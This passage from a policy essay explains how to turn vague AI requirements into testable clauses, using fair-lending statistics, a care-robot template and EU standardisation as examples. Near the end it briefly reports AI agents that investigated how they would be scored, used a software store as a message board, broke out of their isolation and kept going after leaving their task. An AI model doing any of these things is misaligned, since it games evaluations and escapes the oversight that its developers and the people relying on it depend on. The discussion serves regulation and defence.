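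The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is the closest to a fairness requirement. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, it will define measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final standard keeps this approach, providers and deployers will at least partly decide which bias counts as unwanted. An auditor could then confirm that a lender had met its own specification without learning whether that specification was strict. The published scope does not make clear whether the standard will also set its own limits.

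### Rules for drafters

People who write laws and contracts have to do so before these standards are ready. Brookings recommends that they use operational verbs and keep "decide" for people and institutions. It also recommends that a law specify who determines a system's purpose, who sets its thresholds, and who decides how its outputs affect people, and that it name companies along the whole supply chain. For example, instead of "AI verifies identity", a text could state that a particular contractor uses a face-matching algorithm with defined thresholds, trained by a particular developer on specified data.

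Brookings also compares two ways of ordering an image recognition system. One buyer asks for a system that can "see an apple", while another defines the image conditions, the performance threshold and the tolerated error. The second order is more specific and is nearly a testable requirement. Changing the verb adds little, since "the system must classify apples" is as vague as "the system must see apples" until the buyer adds the numbers.

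Naming the actors is more useful because it helps even without numbers. If a text states that the contractor sets the matching threshold, a person wrongly turned away knows whom to ask about it. Brookings itself expects precise wording to improve outcomes only "at the margin", and the earlier evidence on liability supports that estimate.

Schmitz and Bryson offer a framework for government offices that starts from accountability. It has three parts:

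1. Human lines of accountability must be clear and just for every decision that involves or is affected by AI.
2. People must be able to verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate where they use it.
3. An office should introduce AI only where this does not damage its legitimacy, meaning that it faithfully carries out the law, or its stewardship, meaning that it provides long-term stability.

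In the first part, "just" means that the accountable person has something to lose and enough discretion to change the outcome. The recruiter who approves 200 rankings an hour has something to lose but too little discretion. Naming that recruiter in a contract would therefore satisfy the Brookings rule about actors but not this one.

The second part does not require anyone to understand the inside of a model. If a program highlights the disputed points in two documents, an official can check the result by reading both. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that such checking is "always feasible" in a bureaucracy, provided that people can read the inputs and outputs. This is too optimistic, because the inputs don't always contain the right answer. If a program predicts that an applicant won't repay a loan and the bank refuses the loan, no document shows whether the applicant would have repaid.

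The third part concerns whether the office should use AI at all, which no product test can settle. An office that uses one central program might process benefit claims faster but lose the variety of judgement that lets experienced officials question a bad instruction. The program's error rate would not measure that loss.

### A template

Together, these precedents give a template with seven entries. The table shows it filled in for a simple case, a care robot meant to follow the norm of not standing too close to people.

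| Entry | Care robot |
|---|---|
| Who | The provider |
| must show what | That the robot keeps its distance from residents |
| under which conditions | In corridors at least two metres wide, in daylight and night lighting, with residents on foot and in wheelchairs |
| by which measure | The shortest distance in each encounter |
| to which limit | At least one metre in 990 of 1,000 encounters |
| with what evidence | Camera recordings and the robot's logs |
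| checked by whom | A laboratory that the care home chooses |

An empty entry shows what a clause lacks. J3016 specifies conditions but no limit, IEEE 7001 defines a scale but doesn't set the required level, and the phrase "follows the community's norms" fills none of the seven entries. The last entry matters because providers will assess many high-risk systems themselves, though a buyer can ask in the contract for an outside laboratory to do the assessment.

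### "An unambiguous rationale for all decisions"

Under the IEEE's accountability principle, systems should provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". A bank could satisfy this wording by attaching the phrase "insufficient creditworthiness" to every refusal. The phrase is unambiguous, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it, and the program might have refused the loan for another reason.

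A version for a bank could read:

> The bank keeps a record of every refusal for five years: the applicant's data, the software version, the score, the threshold and the name of the manager responsible for the threshold. It tells the applicant which facts lowered the score most. Each year an outside auditor draws 300 refusals at random and reruns the recorded software version on the recorded data. The new score must match the recorded score in all 300 cases. In each case, the score must also rise when the auditor improves a fact the bank gave as a reason.

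The last sentence tests whether the stated reason affected the result. If all 300 cases pass, the share of refusals with a faulty record is probably below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule from the section on verification.

The clause works for a scoring program that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may answer differently each time, so the auditor would have to run each case several times and compare how often the answer changes. The rewritten clause also covers less than the original, because it doesn't establish that the bank's reasons are good. Still, an applicant who learns that a recent change of address lowered the score can argue that it shouldn't have.

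### A system that "resolves norm conflicts"

The committee on embedding values wants systems to set priorities when norms conflict. Suppose a resident has asked the care robot not to enter the bedroom at night, and the robot detects a heavy fall behind the door. Going in would protect the resident's safety but intrude on their privacy.

To call the robot's response "resolving" the conflict suggests that the robot weighs the two. A testable clause gives that task to people:

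> The care home publishes a ranked list of priorities, with the name of the manager who approved it and a record of which residents the manager consulted. The provider shows that, in 3,000 simulated conflicts between listed priorities, the robot always acts on the one ranked highest. If the list does not cover a conflict, the robot calls a nurse within ten seconds and stays where it is. An independent laboratory chooses the simulated cases and repeats a sample of them with the real robot.

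The call to the nurse works like the fallback in J3016. It also addresses the committee's objection that a machine can't simply stop whenever norms conflict. But staying put won't always be safe. A robot blocking a fire exit should move, so the care home has to include that case in its ranking.

Even if a model checker proved that the robot's software obeys the list, the 3,000 trials would still be needed to test its sensors. If the robot passed them all, the estimated upper limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 1,000 for conflicts like those in the simulation.

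The clause drops one of the committee's goals, which was for systems to learn new norms as a community changes. This robot's norms change only when the manager revises the list. The advantage is that a resident who thinks the list ranks privacy too low knows whom to complain to.

### A system that "makes fair lending decisions"

Fair lending could mean that a bank wrongly rejects nearly the same share of creditworthy applicants (those who would have repaid) in two groups. Suppose the bank rejects about 10% of creditworthy applicants, and a regulator allows the rate to differ between the groups by at most 3 percentage points.

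An auditor who finds a gap of 2 points can't simply pass the bank, because chance affects the figure. With *n* creditworthy applicants in each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ *n*)

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the margin is about 2.6 points. If the bank has to show that the real gap is within 3 points, the observed gap plus the margin must stay below 3, so the observed gap must be under about 0.4 points.

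| Creditworthy applicants per group | Margin of error | Largest observed gap that passes | Chance that a bank with no real gap passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 0.4 points | 22% |
| 2,000 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points | 77% |
| 5,000 | 1.2 points | 1.8 points | over 99% |

A bank that treats both groups identically would fail about four times in five with 1,000 applicants per group. With fewer than about 770 per group, no bank could pass, even if the auditor observed no gap. If a regulator wrote "at most 3 points" without a sample size, small banks therefore couldn't satisfy the rule.

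The regulator could reverse the burden of proof and fail a bank only if the evidence shows that the gap exceeds 3 points. With 1,000 applicants per group, the auditor would then need to observe a gap of more than about 5.6 points, and a bank with a real gap of 5 points would probably pass. The limit is 3 points in both versions, but who bears the burden of proof matters at least as much, so a clause has to specify it.

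Larger samples are hard to obtain. If 80% of applicants in each group are creditworthy, the bank needs 6,250 applications from each group to get 5,000 creditworthy applicants per group. If one group submits 5% of all applications, the bank needs 125,000 in total. The auditor also has to know each applicant's group, and data protection law may restrict that.

### The missing outcomes

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. Normally nobody does, because somebody who never received a loan can't repay it. Take one group of 1,250 applicants:

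| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 50 | 950 |
| Rejected | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The real rate of wrongful rejection is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The bank's records contain the whole first row, but only the total of the second. The rate would be zero if all 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 300 out of 1,200, or 25%, if all of them would have repaid. The records are compatible with any rate in between, so they can't show that two groups differ by less than 3 points.

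The bank could approve some rejected applicants at random and see whether they repay. If it approved 30 of the 300, about 10 would repay, but the number could easily be 5 or 15 by chance, which would put the estimated rate anywhere from about 5% to 14%. About 20 of the 30 would default, losing the bank money and damaging their own credit records. A larger experiment would give a more precise estimate but lead to more defaults.

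An auditor could instead look for rejected applicants who borrowed from another bank, but they may have been better risks than the other rejected applicants, and they borrowed on different terms. The auditor could also use a statistical model of approved applicants with similar records to estimate how the rejected applicants would have behaved. This works only if the two groups are alike in everything the records omit, which the auditor can't check without the missing outcomes.

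An auditor can instead submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the scores. This test doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. But a program could pass it while using postcodes as a proxy for group membership, so the test verifies a narrower claim than "fair lending".

A usable clause might therefore require the paired test every year, along with a random approval experiment shared by several banks, and apply the 3-point limit only once the combined sample is large enough. This wording is much clumsier than "makes fair lending decisions", partly because the shorter phrase leaves out how little anyone knows about the people banks reject.

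### Who chooses the number

A limit of 3 points looks technical, but critics can reasonably object that it conceals a moral choice. The choice of measure conceals one too. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 600 of 1,000 in group B. A bank wrongly rejects 10% of the creditworthy applicants in each group and wrongly approves 20% of the others.

| | Group A | Group B |
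|---|---|---|
| Approved | 76% | 62% |
| Defaults among approved applicants | 5% | 13% |

The bank passes the test for wrongful rejections perfectly. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal approval rates would say it disadvantages group B, and someone who compares defaults would say it is more lenient with group B. More careful programming wouldn't help, because the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups repay at different rates, an imperfect score can't equalise both kinds of error and the default rate among approved applicants.

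This choice is harder to see in the word "fair" than in a number, because each reader can assume that "fair" means their own preferred measure. Once the limit is written as 3 points, a consumer organisation can ask why it isn't 1. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish who chose the limit and why, which the template could require as an eighth entry.

European standardisation falls short of that. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, a civil society organisation complained that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the names of the people who draft AI standards, or the minutes of their meetings. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in September 2025. She closed it on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record accompanying a reply from the European Commission (2026), but she asked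 for more transparency. CEN-CENELEC reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But a bank customer who disagreed with a limit in a future standard on bias might still be unable to find out who had argued for it.

### Gaming the measure

Once a measure has consequences, people try to improve their score on it. The bank could close its gap by rejecting more of the creditworthy applicants from group A, which would help nobody. It could also discourage uncertain applicants from group B from applying, or approve them at interest rates so high that they decline the loan. A second limit, such as a maximum of 12% wrongful rejections in either group, prevents the first tactic. To detect the others, an auditor has to look at advertising and interest rates as well as refusals.

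Products can also behave differently during a test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce emissions during the test. AI agents can behave differently during tests without the developer intending it. OpenAI's agents spent days investigating how they would be scored, although nobody had asked them to.

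An assessor can make gaming harder by keeping test cases secret, changing them often and drawing samples from ordinary use. But outsiders can't check whether secret test cases are reasonable. The Volkswagen case also shows why a numerical limit is useful. Researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road and found that they were far above the legal limit. If the law had required only that cars be "environmentally responsible", Volkswagen's lawyers could have disputed the meaning of the phrase, regardless of the measurements.

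### Agents that leave the listed conditions

J3016 can describe where a driving feature works because roads, speeds and weather are easy to list. But its highest level, Level 5, covers anywhere a human driver could reasonably drive, so it gives testers the least definite conditions. The conditions for a general-purpose agent are similarly hard to list. Nobody testing OpenAI's agents would have thought to include "uses an internal software store as a message board" among the situations to try.

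For such agents, a requirement can limit what the system can reach, such as "The booking agent has no password for the patient database." That requirement holds whatever the agent is trying to do, so the hospital doesn't have to predict the agent's plans. A tester can check the requirement by running a hostile program with the agent's permissions and seeing what the program can reach.

This is the best reply to the objection, but it is incomplete. OpenAI also intended its agents to be isolated, and the agents found weaknesses in the isolation. Limits on access also don't prevent an agent from doing harm with the access it has. A booking agent that is allowed to cancel appointments can cancel the wrong ones in too many ways to list. The hospital could limit the damage by requiring a person to approve any cancellations beyond, say, 20 an hour.

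Fallback is also harder for an agent than for a car, which can usually detect that it has left the motorway. An agent may not recognise that it has left its task, or may recognise it and continue, as some of OpenAI's agents did. A separate program therefore has to monitor the agent and stop it when it leaves its task, and the provider has to show how often that program misses a departure.

### Duties where no test exists

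A law can regulate what people do about a risk even when the risk has no agreed measure. For example, nobody can yet state a tolerable rate at which an AI agent generates dangerous intermediate goals, or draw a representative sample of the situations in which it might.

The EU takes this approach for general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them and had instead pointed providers to a Code of Practice. Following the Code brings no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part of the Code about who manages systemic risk inside a company. Under that part, a provider must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the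 people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

Some of these duties are easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can ask who owns a risk and find out whether that person had the budget for the tests they requested. But a healthy risk culture is almost as hard to verify as a machine's ethics. The report gives a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities, which it considers the area most in need of clarification.

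Process duties can cover at least the following:

- keeping logs that an investigator can use after an incident
- naming someone who may stop the system without asking permission
- reporting near misses to a regulator by a deadline
- repeating tests after each significant update
- recording who accepted a risk that nobody could measure

Some requirements can be made testable by adding a time limit. "Staff can shut down the agent" becomes testable if an inspector can call an unannounced drill and staff must shut the agent down within five minutes. Similarly, if a rule had named who at OpenAI had to review warning signs, and within how many hours, an inspector could have checked compliance before the attack on Hugging Face.

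A company can perform every process duty and still sell a harmful product. Complete logs, a named risk owner and a successful drill show an auditor that the company is prepared to notice and stop a failure, but not how often the system fails. Regulators should therefore ask for measurements as well as paperwork wherever a measure exists. If there is none, they can at least require the provider to tell buyers so and to leave claims it cannot test, such as "ethical judgement", out of its marketing.
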